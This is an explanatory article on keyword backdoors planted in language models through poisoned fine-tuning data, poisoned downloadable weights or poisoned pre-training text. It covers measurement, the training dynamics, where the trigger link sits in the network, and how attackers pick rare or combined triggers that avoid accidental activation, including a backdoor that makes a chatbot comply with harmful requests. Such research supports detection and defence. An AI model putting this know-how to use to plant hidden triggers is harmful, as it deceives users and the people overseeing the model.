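# Keyword backdoors from poisoned fine-tuning of pre-trained language models

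## What a backdoor is and where poison can enter a language model

A backdoor is a behaviour, trained into a language model, that appears only when the input contains a certain feature, called the trigger. In text, the trigger is usually a keyword, a name or a short phrase. Attackers create a backdoor by adding training examples that pair the trigger with a response they choose. The model learns this pairing along with its legitimate task, so it seems normal to a user who never types the trigger.

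Backdoors are a practical worry because few people train a language model from scratch. In pre-training, a developer trains a model on a very large body of text until it predicts words well. This produces a set of weights, the numbers that determine what the model outputs for a given input. In fine-tuning, someone continues training from those weights on a smaller dataset, for one task or style of behaviour. This reuse is called transfer learning, and the main reason for it is cost. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) point out in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* that pre-training is too expensive for most practitioners, so they download weights that somebody else has published. In one example of fine-tuning, three passes through a set of labelled film-review sentences turned BERT, a language model that Google published in 2018, into a sentiment classifier with 92.9% accuracy.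 Chatbots and agents go through a longer process called post-training: supervised fine-tuning on model answers, preference training on comparisons between answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs.

Kurita and colleagues describe a classifier that labels film reviews positive or negative, which an attacker has poisoned so that the token "cf" switches the label to positive. (A token is the unit in which a model reads text, either a word or a piece of one.) The classifier labels a scathing review "negative", but it labels the same review "positive" when "cf" is inserted. The token means nothing, so a human reader still sees a scathing review. In their experiment, inserting the token raised the classifier's confidence in "positive" from 0.10% to 100% for one sentence about a lifeless film. The label "positive" is the target behaviour here, and a training review that contains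 "cf" and is labelled "positive" is a poisoned example.

The target behaviour can be a way of responding, such as agreeing with the user, rather than a label. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) fine-tuned small language models to answer questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In a fraction of the training examples, he put a short phrase before the question and changed the answer to agree with the user. The resulting models corrected users unless the phrase was present, in which case they agreed with whatever the user had suggested.

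The US standards institute NIST (2025) distinguishes backdoors from other uses of poisoned data. An availability attack makes the model worse for everybody, and targeted poisoning changes the output on a few specific inputs. A backdoor works on any input that contains the attacker's pattern, so it is more useful to an attacker than a targeted change and much harder to notice than a general loss of quality.

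### Two measures, worked out on 100 reviews

Researchers describe a backdoored model with two numbers. Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free inputs that the model handles correctly. Attack success rate is the share of test inputs containing the trigger that make the model show the target behaviour.

Suppose there are 100 test reviews, 50 positive and 50 negative, none of them containing "cf". The poisoned classifier gets 47 of the positive and 45 of the negative ones right, so its clean accuracy is 92%. An attacker then inserts "cf" into the 50 negative reviews, and the classifier labels 49 of them positive, so the attack success rate is 98%.

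The second calculation leaves out the 50 positive reviews because a classifier with no backdoor would correctly label perhaps 47 of them positive. It would also mislabel perhaps 4 of the negative reviews as positive, so counting all 100 reviews would give it an "attack success rate" of 51%. *BITE* (2022), a paper on text backdoors, therefore counts only test items whose true label differs from the target. Kurita and colleagues do the same and call the result the label flip rate.

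Ordinary errors still inflate the attack success rate a little. In the invented example, the classifier trained on clean data mislabels 4 of the 50 negative reviews containing "cf", or 8%, even though it has no backdoor. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022) propose a correction for this in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*. They train one model on clean data and one on poisoned data, run both on the same triggered inputs, and subtract the clean model's success rate from the poisoned model's. In the example, the result is 98 minus 8, or 90 percentage points.

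Correcting for a clean model's success rate makes little difference for keyword triggers, so a rate near 100% for an inserted word can stand more or less as it is. On a standard set of film-review sentences, Shen and colleagues measured 8.92% for a clean BERT and 100% for a poisoned one. The correction is much larger for triggers that consist of a writing style. When they rewrote the sentences as poetry or in the manner of the Bible, Shakespeare or song lyrics, a clean BERT already gave the target label 79% to 85% of the time, and poisoning raised this only to between 91% and 95%. The rewriting had sometimes changed what a sentence meant, or had produced text so unlike the training data that the classifier mislabelled it. A high success rate for a style trigger is therefore hard to interpret without the clean model's rate.

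Attack success rate also means little without clean accuracy. A broken classifier that labels everything positive would have a perfect attack success rate, but its clean accuracy on the 100 reviews above would be 50%, so its owner would reject it. The owner can usually measure only clean accuracy, because measuring attack success rate requires the trigger. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes a user who tests the model on data held back from training and accepts it if its accuracy reaches some threshold. The test doesn't reveal the backdoor because no test item contains the trigger. If an unpoisoned film-review classifier scores 93% and the poisoned one 92%, the owner is unlikely to investigate the difference.

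Some studies report a third metric, near-trigger accuracy. This is the share of inputs with a similar but wrong trigger, such as "cg" instead of "cf", that do not activate the backdoor.

### From stop signs to language models

Early work on backdoors used images. Gu and colleagues noted that many users paid someone else to train their networks, and studied what a dishonest trainer could return. Their traffic-sign detector mistook more than 90% of stop signs for speed-limit signs when the signs had a sticker the size of a Post-it note on them, while its average accuracy on ordinary signs stayed within three points of a clean detector's. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, showed that an attack could work without a dishonest trainer. Their attacker could only add images to the training set, and knew neither the model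 nor the rest of the data. Adding about 50 poisoned images to some 600,000 clean ones was enough to make a face-recognition system identify photographs with a certain pattern as a chosen person more than 90% of the time, and a pair of reading glasses could serve as a physical trigger. Dai and Chen (2019), in *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems*, applied data poisoning to film reviews. They inserted an innocuous sentence into negative reviews, relabelled them positive and added them to the training data of an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text in sequence. At a poisoning rate of 1% (100 poisoned reviews for a training set of 10,000), the longest of their three trigger sentences succeeded about 95% of the time, and accuracy on clean reviews barely moved from 84.5%. However, the LSTM was not a pre-trained language model, and no later owner would train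 it further. In 2020, Kurita and colleagues built backdoors into BERT, which is pre-trained, that could survive the user's own fine-tuning.

### Three ways in

These experiments differ in what the attacker can touch. For a language model there are three places where poison can enter.

| Route | What the attacker controls | What the attacker must know | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned examples in the fine-tuning data | Some of the examples | The task and the response to aim for; little or nothing about the model | A dataset with some odd examples in it, and a fine-tuned model that passes its tests |
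| Poisoned weights offered for download | Every weight in the published model | The user's likely task, and a dataset for it or for something similar | A model that fine-tunes normally on the user's own clean data |
| Poisoned documents in the pre-training text | Some of the documents that a developer collects | Which sources the developer draws on | The genuine model from its genuine developer |

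Poisoning the fine-tuning data requires the least of an attacker. Shen and colleagues note that users often train on data labelled by third parties, and both Chen and colleagues and Dai and Chen point to insiders who can add examples unobserved. However, the victim has the poisoned data and can read it, and each added example makes discovery more likely.

An attacker who publishes weights does not have this problem, because the poisoned data never leave the attacker's machine. Kurita and colleagues imagine someone who sets up a false mirror of a well-known model, or who advertises a version specialised for some field. But the user will then train the model again on clean data, which can overwrite the backdoor. When Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of a backdoored detector of American traffic signs to recognise Swedish ones, the trigger, a sticker, still did harm, but far less reliably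 than before. The retrained network's accuracy was 74.9% on ordinary Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the sticker, while a clean network scored 70.2% on signs with the sticker.

Pre-training text is the most remote of the three entry points. NIST lists the internet data used to train large models among the things an attacker can manipulate, and the attacker needs no contact with the eventual user. However, the attacker has almost no control over what happens next. The developer may filter the documents out, the rest of the text dilutes them, and post-training follows. This route is also the hardest for the user to check. A checksum, a short code that confirms a downloaded file is identical to the original, will expose a tampered copy of a model, but if the original was poisoned, the file will still pass.

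For the attack to work, the trigger has to reach the model after the backdoor is planted. NIST says that backdoor attacks are the only ones that need control of both the training data and the test data. The attacker does need both when the trigger is "cf", which nobody writes in a film review by accident. But the requirement seems too strict when the trigger is a company's name, because ordinary reviewers would supply it without knowing that it is a trigger.

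The backdoor in a "pre-trained model" is often added after pre-training, which causes confusion because the phrase suggests that the pre-training text was poisoned. Kurita and colleagues took the published BERT, which they had no reason to think was poisoned, and trained it further on a dataset in which half the examples contained a trigger. They then treated the result as the "pre-trained" model that an unsuspecting user would download. Here "pre-trained" means only that the model is the user's starting point for fine-tuning, not that the backdoor was added during pre-training. The second row of the table shows this order of clean pre-training, the attacker's extra training, and the user's fine-tuning. No one could arrange for half of a developer's web-scale text to contain a trigger, so a success of this kind is weak evidence about whether poisoned documents on the internet could plant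 a backdoor.

The first two rows can also overlap. If a company fine-tunes a model on data that an outsider has poisoned and then publishes the result, the next user downloads poisoned weights. The training run is the same in both cases, which differ only in whether the victim trained the model or downloaded it. Khilar's experiments fit both rows, since he creates the backdoor by poisoned fine-tuning but writes from the standpoint of an auditor who receives the finished weights and has never seen the data.

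### Adversarial triggers

A keyword can change a classifier's prediction even if nobody has poisoned the classifier. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) searched for a string of words that would make an unpoisoned sentiment classifier label any positive review negative. They started by putting a repeated filler word in front of a batch of positive reviews. They then used the model's gradients, which indicate how a small change in the input would change the prediction, to estimate which replacement words would push the output furthest towards "negative". They swapped those words in and repeated the step until the string stopped improving. The resulting string of three unrelated words cut accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%.

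From the outside this looks much like a backdoor. Kurita and colleagues explain that Wallace and colleagues hold the weights fixed and search for a trigger, whereas a backdoor attacker chooses the trigger and changes the weights. Searching requires no access to training, and strings found on one model often work on others, but the attacker must accept whatever words the search returns. A backdoor attacker must find a way to influence training, but can choose any keyword and usually has a higher success rate. Gu and colleagues compare adversarial inputs to bugs in a model that nobody deliberately corrupted. They expect backdoors to remain possible even if such bugs are fixed, because neural networks are supposed to recognise features of the input and treat them specially.

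Comparison with a clean model, which Shen and colleagues recommend, also helps to tell backdoor triggers from adversarial ones, because an adversarial trigger works on an unpoisoned model, while "cf" does almost nothing there. Wallace and colleagues tested models that read two sentences and judge whether the second follows from the first or contradicts it. When they put the word "nobody" in front of the second sentence, one model mislabelled 99.43% of the pairs in which the second sentence did follow as contradictions. No attacker had touched the training data. The word exploited a bias already in the dataset, which the model had learned as readily as it would have learned a planted keyword. Such a strong effect therefore doesn't prove an attack, and an investigator has to try the same word on a model trained without the suspect data.

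## How fine-tuning on poisoned text ties a keyword to a response

An attacker who poisons fine-tuning data does not change the training procedure, which the victim runs as usual on both clean and poisoned examples. For each example, the training program computes the probability that the model assigns to the given answer and converts it into a loss, a number that is larger when the answer is less probable. It then adjusts each trainable weight slightly to lower the loss. Fine-tuning usually lasts several epochs, or passes through the whole dataset.

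### One loss for clean and poisoned examples

Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, define the poisoned model as the set of weights that minimises the loss over the clean and the poisoned data together. With the two kinds of data written separately, the loss is:

Loss(θ) = − Σ log p(y | x, θ) − Σ log p(y′ | g(x, t), θ)

The symbol θ stands for the model's weights. The first sum runs over the clean examples, where y is the correct answer to the input x. The second runs over the poisoned examples, where g(x, t) is an input with the trigger t added and y′ is the attacker's answer. The answer is a label in a classifier and a whole reply in a chatbot. The reply's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens.

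A model can make both sums small at once by answering normally when t is absent and giving y′ when t is present. The two sums conflict only if clean examples also contain the trigger, which is why a backdoor can leave clean accuracy almost unchanged. The second sum can have far fewer terms than the first. For example, Iwahana and colleagues trained on 20,000 clean instructions and 200 poisoned ones.

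### The keyword's weight in a toy classifier

A toy sentiment classifier shows what the second sum does to a single weight. The numbers are an illustration, not a measurement. The classifier computes a score for each review, called the logit, and turns it into a probability of "positive":

z = s + w·k and p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here s is the part of the score that comes from the review's ordinary words, and for now it stays fixed. The value of k is 1 if the review contains the keyword and 0 if it doesn't, and w is the keyword's weight, which starts at 0.

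The classifier correctly gives a negative review with s = −4 a probability of only 0.018 of being "positive". The attacker copies the review, inserts the keyword and labels the copy "positive". The classifier still gives the copy a probability of 0.018, but its label is now 1. For this kind of loss, the gradient on w is the probability minus the label, multiplied by k. The copy has k = 1, so its gradient is 0.018 − 1, or about −0.98. Training moves a weight against its gradient, so w increases. A clean review without the keyword has k = 0, so its gradient on w is zero whatever its label.

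| Keyword weight w | Logit of the triggered review | Probability of "positive" | Gradient on w from one poisoned copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 0.018 | −0.982 |
| 2 | −2 | 0.119 | −0.881 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.500 | −0.500 |
| 6 | +2 | 0.881 | −0.119 |
| 8 | +4 | 0.982 | −0.018 |

When the keyword's weight is 8, the triggered review has a logit of 4, so its probability of being positive equals the original review's probability of being negative. The original doesn't contain the keyword, so its logit stays at −4.

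Suppose the dataset contains ten such copies. At the starting value of w, their gradients add up to about −9.8 over an epoch. The total is the same with 1,000 other reviews or 100,000, because each of those contributes zero. This also holds when the data is split into batches, since extra clean reviews only add batches that leave w unchanged. With a learning rate of 0.1 (the factor by which the program multiplies each gradient before changing the weight) and one update per review, w passes 4 and the predicted label flips after about five epochs. Reaching 8 takes more than sixty, because the gradients shrink as the model's predictions on the poisoned copies get closer to their labels.

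This independence from the clean data requires that the trainer fix the number of epochs and that clean reviews not use the keyword. If the trainer instead fixes the number of updates, each poisoned review comes up less often as the clean dataset grows. If a clean negative review contains the keyword, it pushes w back down, and the push is stronger when w is higher.

### Why training settles on the keyword

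Raising w is only one way to fit the poisoned reviews, and keeping s fixed leaves out the others. In a real classifier, every word in a poisoned review has its own weights, and training adjusts all of them in response to the mistaken prediction.

Suppose each of the ten poisoned reviews contains one word that occurs nowhere else in the data. The classifier could memorise the ten reviews by raising the weights of those words, but each rare word's weight is raised only once per epoch, while the keyword's is raised ten times. By the time the ten reviews reach a logit of +4, the keyword's weight is about 7.3 and each rare word's weight is about 0.7. A new negative review that contains the keyword and none of the rare words then has a logit of about +3.3, or a 96% probability of "positive", so the backdoor works on reviews that the classifier has never seen.

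Machine-learning researchers call a feature like this a shortcut, meaning a simple cue that predicts the training label without the analysis that the task seems to need. One shortcut arose by accident in an unpoisoned dataset, where Wallace and colleagues found that the word "nobody" was a strong cue for contradiction. A planted keyword predicts the label especially well because the attacker can make sure that it has no exceptions.

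If all ten poisoned reviews contain the word "film", its weight receives the same ten pushes as the keyword's. If the dataset contained only these reviews, the two weights would rise together and each would stop at 4. A negative review with only one of the two words would then have a logit of 0. Clean negative reviews prevent this because they contain "film" with the opposite label and push its weight back down. The keyword's weight must then supply the whole change in the logit.

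*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study in which training a language model on 90 poisoned examples alone gave it a persona that appeared with or without the trigger. When the training set also included 3,000 benign examples, the persona appeared only with the trigger.

In some of their own experiments, the poisoned examples had hardly any effect until they added clean ones. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model, on 600 requests to name a bird. Each request began with the name "Michael", and each answer was an obsolete bird name from an 1838 book. When they then asked the model unrelated questions containing "Michael", it answered in a 19th-century manner about 8% of the time. After they added 20,000 clean requests, which contained other names and had current bird names as answers, the rate rose to 71.9% for questions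 containing "Michael" and stayed low for questions with other names.

A small image classifier behaved similarly. Clarke and colleagues put a white patch on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all "7". The classifier then almost always read a patched 0 to 4 as a 7, but it misread only 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s, which had never carried a patch in training. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled 0s to 4s without the patch raised that error rate to 60.5%. Adding the same number of clean 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead lowered it to 6.2%, so the increase came from adding clean images of the same digits that had been poisoned, not from the amount of clean data alone.

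These experiments mostly measure whether a backdoor spreads to inputs unlike the poisoned ones. This is a harder test than the usual one, in which an attacker poisons film reviews and then triggers the backdoor in other film reviews. The patched 0s to 4s correspond to the usual test, and the clean contrast made almost no difference for them.

Clarke and colleagues offer a small regression model as an explanation. It has one feature for the training task and one for the trigger, and a penalty for moving away from the original model. The share of the trained behaviour that appears on an unrelated prompt containing the trigger is:

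share = 1 / (1 + c/n + c/(a + q·m))

Here n is the number of poisoned examples and m the number of clean ones. The factor q, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the clean tasks resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c measure how strongly changes tied to the task and to the trigger, respectively, are penalised. Clarke and colleagues assume that c is much larger than a, because a name is a small part of the input and its coefficient would have to change a lot to alter the response. With only poisoned data, the solution with the lowest penalty is therefore to tie the behaviour to the task.

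They illustrate the formula with a = 50 and c = 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples, the share is 0.03 if there are no clean examples and 0.76 if there are 100,000 clean examples of exactly the same kind (q = 1). With only 500 poisoned examples, it can't exceed 0.25, however much clean data there is. In this model, the number of poisoned examples limits how high the share can go, and the clean examples determine how close it gets to that limit.

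The formula fits the general shape of their curves, but it can't describe the whole mechanism. It predicts that poisoned data alone should never be enough, but one of their models learned the backdoor from 50,000 or more poisoned examples without any clean data. The formula also leaves out the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. In one experiment, they trained a model to answer in German whenever "Michael" appeared. This worked with AdamW, a common optimiser that scales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, but failed completely with plain gradient descent, the rule in the toy classifier. Extra clean data also helped only up to a point. When the poisoned examples became so rare that the average batch contained less than one, the backdoor weakened again.

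### What pre-training contributes

The toy classifier starts with two things that a new network would have to learn: a score that already separates good reviews from bad, and a feature that already registers the keyword. A pre-trained model comes close to having both. It has a separate vector for every token in its vocabulary, including meaningless ones, and its layers already compute things such as the sentiment of a sentence or the language of a passage. Fine-tuning mostly has to connect existing features to an answer, and a few hundred examples can be enough for that. (How few will do for a backdoor is the subject of a later section.)

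Pre-training helps the legitimate task at least as much as it helps the backdoor, so the model may not learn the backdoor's simple shortcut first. In *Moderate-fitting as a Natural Backdoor Defender for Pre-trained Language Models* (NeurIPS 2022), Zhu, Qin and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a 2019 successor to BERT, on poisoned film-review sentences and measured clean accuracy and attack success at regular intervals. Clean accuracy rose first, followed by attack success.

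They also mapped the model's internal representations in two dimensions at two points in training. At the earlier point, negative reviews with a trigger word lay almost on top of ordinary negative reviews, so the model was still treating them alike. By the later point, the reviews with trigger words had moved away from the ordinary ones and formed four clusters, one for each trigger word in the training data. The model had evidently not merged the four words into a single "trigger" feature, although all of them led to the same label.

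Zhu and colleagues say the model learns the task first and only then the trigger. Their own figures suggest the order is less strict than that for one type of trigger, an inserted sentence.

| Epochs of fine-tuning | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.77% | 35.20% |
| 2 | 93.03% | 86.95% |
| 10 | 94.89% | 99.89% |
| 15 | 94.62% | 100.00% |

After one epoch, the backdoor worked on a third of the inputs, and the model's accuracy was about four points below its best. After the second epoch, the model had learned most of the backdoor. It learned the backdoor more slowly than the task, but the two overlapped.

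The separation was much cleaner for inserted words when Zhu and colleagues limited how much the model could change, by forcing all changes to its weights through a bottleneck of a few numbers. With 32 numbers, clean accuracy was 94.51% and attack success 97.15%. With 4 numbers, clean accuracy was still 93.68%, but attack success fell to 8.11%, about the rate at which Shen and colleagues found that a clean BERT mislabelled such reviews. Learning the keyword evidently required a larger change to the pre-trained model than learning the task, which required very little.

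Models learn a backdoor more slowly than the main task partly because poisoned examples are rare. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 6,920 film-review sentences mixed with 464 news items to be sorted by topic, none of which contained a trigger. The model scored 93.68% on the reviews and 83.92% on the news after one epoch, and 94.95% and 92.79% after ten. The news task lagged as a backdoor does because it had fewer examples.

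Pre-training also seems to be part of the reason the model learns its main task before the backdoor. Earlier researchers had found the reverse order in image classifiers, whose loss on poisoned images fell much faster than their loss on clean ones. Zhu and colleagues point out that those classifiers were not pre-trained. When they fine-tuned a pre-trained image classifier at a low learning rate, it learned to recognise the objects before it learned a patch trigger. A fixed patch is easier to learn from scratch than the difference between cats and dogs, but a pre-trained network already has features for cats and dogs. The order also depends on the trigger. When the trigger was a faint pattern blended into the whole image, neither shorter training nor a lower learning rate prevented the backdoor.

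These measurements come from small models, and the order of learning may differ in a model with billions of parameters. Clarke and colleagues later fine-tuned all the weights of Gemma-3-4b-it, which has 4 billion parameters, on poisoned examples that were lists of numbers without a word of German. The model learned to answer "Michael" in German, but in most runs the rate of German answers to "Michael" fell back to zero in later epochs. More training therefore doesn't always strengthen a backdoor, at least when the poisoned examples carry such a faint signal.

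### Where the link sits in the network

A language model turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which copy information from one token's position to another's, and a block that processes each position separately. A keyword can change the response only if attention heads carry its effect to the position where the model produces the answer.

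Attention is an obvious candidate for the link between keyword and response, and several studies have found unusual attention patterns when the keyword is present. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that in a backdoored BERT, a small set of heads attends far more to trigger tokens than to other tokens, which doesn't happen in clean models. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) describes heads in several models whose attention patterns become highly uniform when a trigger is present. A head's attention weights across all tokens add up to 1, and *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) reports that the average weight on the meaningless token "cf" was 0.37 and 0.48 in poisoned versions of Llama2-7B and Qwen3-8B, respectively.

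To test whether a response depends on a token, researchers intervene in the model's computation. High attention to the token isn't proof, since a head may attend to it and have little influence on the output. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) ran such interventions in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, using Gaperon, a family of models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Gaperon's developers deliberately included a harmless backdoor in the pre-training text. One three-word Latin phrase makes the model switch from English to French, and another makes it switch to German.

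Lasnier and colleagues used a method called activation patching. They ran each model on a text with a fake trigger, a Latin phrase as long as the real trigger but with no effect. They then replaced the output of one layer or one head with its output from a run with the real trigger, and measured how much more probable the French or German continuation became. If replacing one component's output restores much of the trigger's effect, that component carries the information that the trigger was present.

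The information formed early, between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the layers, and usually at the position of the trigger's last token. In the largest model, it formed within the first four to seven layers. The heads that acted on it were mostly in the upper layers. Lasnier and colleagues compared the ten heads that mattered most for the trigger with the ten that mattered most when the model continued ordinary French or German text. The two lists shared three to six heads, depending on the model and the language, whereas chance would produce almost no overlap. The researchers conclude that the trigger "hijacks" the machinery the model already uses to choose a language.

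A follow-up study, *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), qualifies that result. In the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon, the trigger's signal passes through the network in a form separate from the model's normal representation of which language it is using. Someone searching the middle layers for "French" would therefore miss the signal. The two results are compatible if the signal reaches the model's ordinary language components only near the end of the network.

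Both studies concern a backdoor from pre-training, so they are indirect evidence about fine-tuning. Iwahana and colleagues found a similar division in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters that they had fine-tuned. They planted two backdoors in the same model, both making it comply with requests it would normally refuse. They computed the average change each trigger caused in every layer and compared the directions of the two changes by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In the lower layers, the similarity varied with the type of trigger. In the middle and later layers, it reached 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type, such as two different keywords, and was still 0.6 to 0.8 for a keyword and a writing style.

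The lower layers may recognise the particular trigger, while the later layers produce the response, whatever the trigger was. Iwahana and colleagues call the evidence suggestive. Two backdoors with the same target behaviour lead to similar outputs, which alone may make their later layers look alike.

Khilar provides the most direct evidence of where in the network fine-tuning creates the link between trigger and response. He took his small backdoored models, which agree with a user's wrong answer when the trigger phrase is present, and reset chosen layers to their values from before fine-tuning. The backdoor still worked after he reset any four neighbouring layers. To disable it, he had to reset the first 7 layers in one model, the first 9 in another and the first 15 in a third. He summarises this as roughly the first eight layers, with considerable redundancy, and sees support for it in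 Lasnier and colleagues' report that the link forms early. The agreement is loose, since one of his three models needed 15 layers reset.

Another of Khilar's results is consistent with this, though it seems at first to contradict it. He restored the original values of all the weights that his method for finding triggers examines, and the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. The method examines only every second layer among the first nine, and within those layers only the matrices that read the layer's input. The changes that remained in the other matrices and in the layers between were enough for the attack to work.

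The early layers don't have to hold the link between keyword and response. When Khilar kept the first six layers fixed during fine-tuning, the attack success rate was still 100%. He then kept the first thirteen fixed and, after fine-tuning, added random changes to them about as large as those an ordinary fine-tune makes. The rate was 100% in all eight models. The later layers had learned to respond to the keyword using the output of the unchanged early layers. When he instead gave the same thirteen layers the changes from a real, clean fine-tune, which were no larger, four of the eight backdoors stopped working. His explanation is that a coherent change disturbs the representations that the later layers have learned to use, while random noise mostly doesn't.

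Fine-tuning thus seems to store the link in whichever weights it can change, and to spread it over many of them. Khilar's models have at most half a billion parameters and learned a single artificial task. He also kept the token vectors fixed in every run, so the models could not use the keyword's own vector, the simplest place to store it.

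## Which keywords work and how exactly the model matches them

The keyword in the toy classifier appeared in no clean review, so training on clean reviews never lowered its weight. Few real words are completely absent from clean data. If an attacker picks a common word, clean training examples will contradict the link between that word and the attacker's label, and ordinary users will later trigger the backdoor by accident. A very rare word avoids both problems but looks out of place in a sentence.

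### Common and rare words

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Plants the Trigger*, counted words in collections of chatbot conversations by round (one user message and its reply) before choosing a trigger. In one collection, UltraChat, "the" occurs in 99.5% of rounds, "dormant" in 0.057% and "petrichor" in 0.008%.

The expected number of accidental activations is:

activations = N · f · a

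Here N is the number of rounds, f is the share that contain the keyword, and a is the share of those in which the backdoor fires. If a is 1, a backdoor tied to "the" would fire in about 99,530 of 100,000 UltraChat rounds, and one tied to "petrichor" in about 8. The table gives these counts for other words and for WildChat, a collection of logs from real ChatGPT users.

| Word | Activations per 100,000 rounds, UltraChat | Activations per 100,000 rounds, WildChat | Poisoned share of training examples with the word |
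|---|---|---|---|
| the | 99,530 | 93,155 | 1% |
| explain | 5,672 | 5,270 | 15% |
| python | 963 | 3,944 | 51% |
| dormant | 57 | 193 | 95% |
| petrichor | 8 | 4 | 99% |

The last column shows why common words are also hard to learn as keywords. It assumes 200 poisoned examples and 20,000 clean ones, as used by Iwahana and colleagues, with each word occurring in the clean examples at its UltraChat rate. About 19,900 clean examples with normal answers then contain "the", compared with 200 poisoned ones. A model that could see only whether the word was present would minimise its loss by giving the attacker's answer a probability of 1% for "the" and 95% for "dormant". A real model can also use the rest of the input, so a common word may still work if it is in an unusual place or appears with other words.

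The counts also depend on the source of the text. "Dormant" is more than three times as common in WildChat as in UltraChat, so an attacker who relied on UltraChat would underestimate how often users would trigger the backdoor by accident. Similarly, "cf" is rare in film reviews but is a standard abbreviation in scholarly writing.

Even a rare word may turn up in testing. A tester who tried 1,000 typical UltraChat rounds would have a 43% chance of seeing "dormant" at least once, and an 8% chance of seeing "petrichor". They might not notice the backdoor, because the target behaviour may need more than the keyword. Zhang and colleagues' backdoor makes a chatbot comply with harmful requests if the word appeared in its previous answer. When the next question was harmless, the models answered normally at least 97% of the time. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, and these requests were no more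 likely than others to follow the word, "dormant" would cause about one accidental activation in 500,000 WildChat rounds.

Zhang and colleagues chose "dormant" over rarer words because it fits conversations about volcanoes, bank accounts and biology, whereas "petrichor" is hard to bring up naturally. The choice among uncommon words seems to have little effect on how well models learn the backdoor. In four models fine-tuned on 1,000 conversations, of which 50 to 200 were poisoned, "dormant" had a success rate of 84% to 100%. The rates for "innate" and "recessive" ranged from 73% to 100% and were mostly above 90%.

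Meaningless tokens are at least as easy to learn. *Backdoor Attacks with Input-unique Triggers in NLP* (2023) compared several attacks on classifiers and found that Kurita and colleagues' method, which inserts tokens such as "tq", generally had the highest success rate. The paper attributes this to the tokens being so conspicuous that the classifier recognises them at once, though they also make the text less fluent.

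A rare token can still occur as a piece of a more common word. Yang, Lin and colleagues noticed in *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models* (2021) that some swear words contain pieces identical to their rare trigger tokens. They think this is why further training on clean tweets cut one backdoor's success rate to 34%, while the rate for backdoors in film-review classifiers stayed near 96%.

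### Phrases that fire in part

A model easily learns a long trigger sentence, which almost never occurs word for word in normal text, but fragments of the sentence are much more common. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on film reviews using a trigger from Dai and Chen's earlier attack, a sentence saying that the reviewer had watched the film with friends at a nearby cinema the previous weekend. They then inserted shorter versions of the sentence into negative reviews.

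| Inserted text | Labelled positive by clean model | Labelled positive by backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| The whole sentence | 6.21% | 95.97% |
| Watched it with friends | 6.90% | 94.41% |
| Watched it last weekend | 6.70% | 92.65% |
| Watched it at a nearby cinema | 5.77% | 39.59% |

People often write such things in film reviews, so the classifier's users could discover the backdoor without looking for it.

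Yang and colleagues call this measure the false triggered rate: the attack success rate of a text that resembles the trigger but isn't the trigger. They insert the text into test reviews because too few contain it already. The rate therefore corresponds to a in the formula above and doesn't measure f. A false triggered rate of 94% means that the classifier mislabels nearly all ordinary negative reviews that contain the fragment, not 94% of all ordinary negative reviews.

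The toy classifier shows why part of a trigger can work. Suppose the trigger consists of three words that always appear together in the poisoned reviews. Their weights rise together, so each needs to reach only about 2.7 to lift a negative review's logit from −4 to +4. A review with two of the words then has a logit of about +1.3, or a 79% probability of "positive", because no training example has taught the classifier to require all three.

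### Examples that sharpen the match

An attacker can train the model to respond only to the full trigger by including examples that contain part of it and have normal answers. In Yang and colleagues' version, the trigger is a set of three ordinary words, such as "friends", "cinema" and "weekend". The poisoned reviews contain all three words and have the attacker's label. Other reviews contain only two of the words and keep their correct labels. These must include both positive and negative reviews, because if a word pair appeared only in negative reviews, the model would learn to associate it with the negative label, creating a second backdoor.

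The toy classifier can't learn this rule well because it only adds up weights. If each of the three words has a weight of 1.6, a review with a starting score of −4 has a 69% probability of "positive" with all three words and 31% with two. But a harsher review with a starting score of −6 stays negative even with all three. A language model can combine words in its layers, so it can form a feature that is active only when all three are present.

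Yang and colleagues compared a whole trigger sentence with three words taken from it. They used three sets of reviews and two sets of online comments that the model had to check for abuse. The false triggered rates are averages over five plausible fragments.

| Dataset | Sentence: attack success | Sentence: false triggered | Three words: attack success | Three words: false triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
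| IMDB (film reviews) | 95.97% | 63.85% | 95.66% | 8.35% |
| Amazon (reviews) | 99.50% | 55.23% | 99.98% | 4.11% |
| Yelp (reviews) | 98.54% | 72.02% | 97.18% | 5.50% |
| Twitter (comments) | 99.98% | 88.00% | 99.97% | 8.89% |
| Jigsaw (comments) | 99.49% | 99.23% | 98.50% | 10.27% |

On IMDB, a clean model mislabels 6% to 7% of such reviews anyway, so the backdoor probably accounts for little of the remaining 8.35%.

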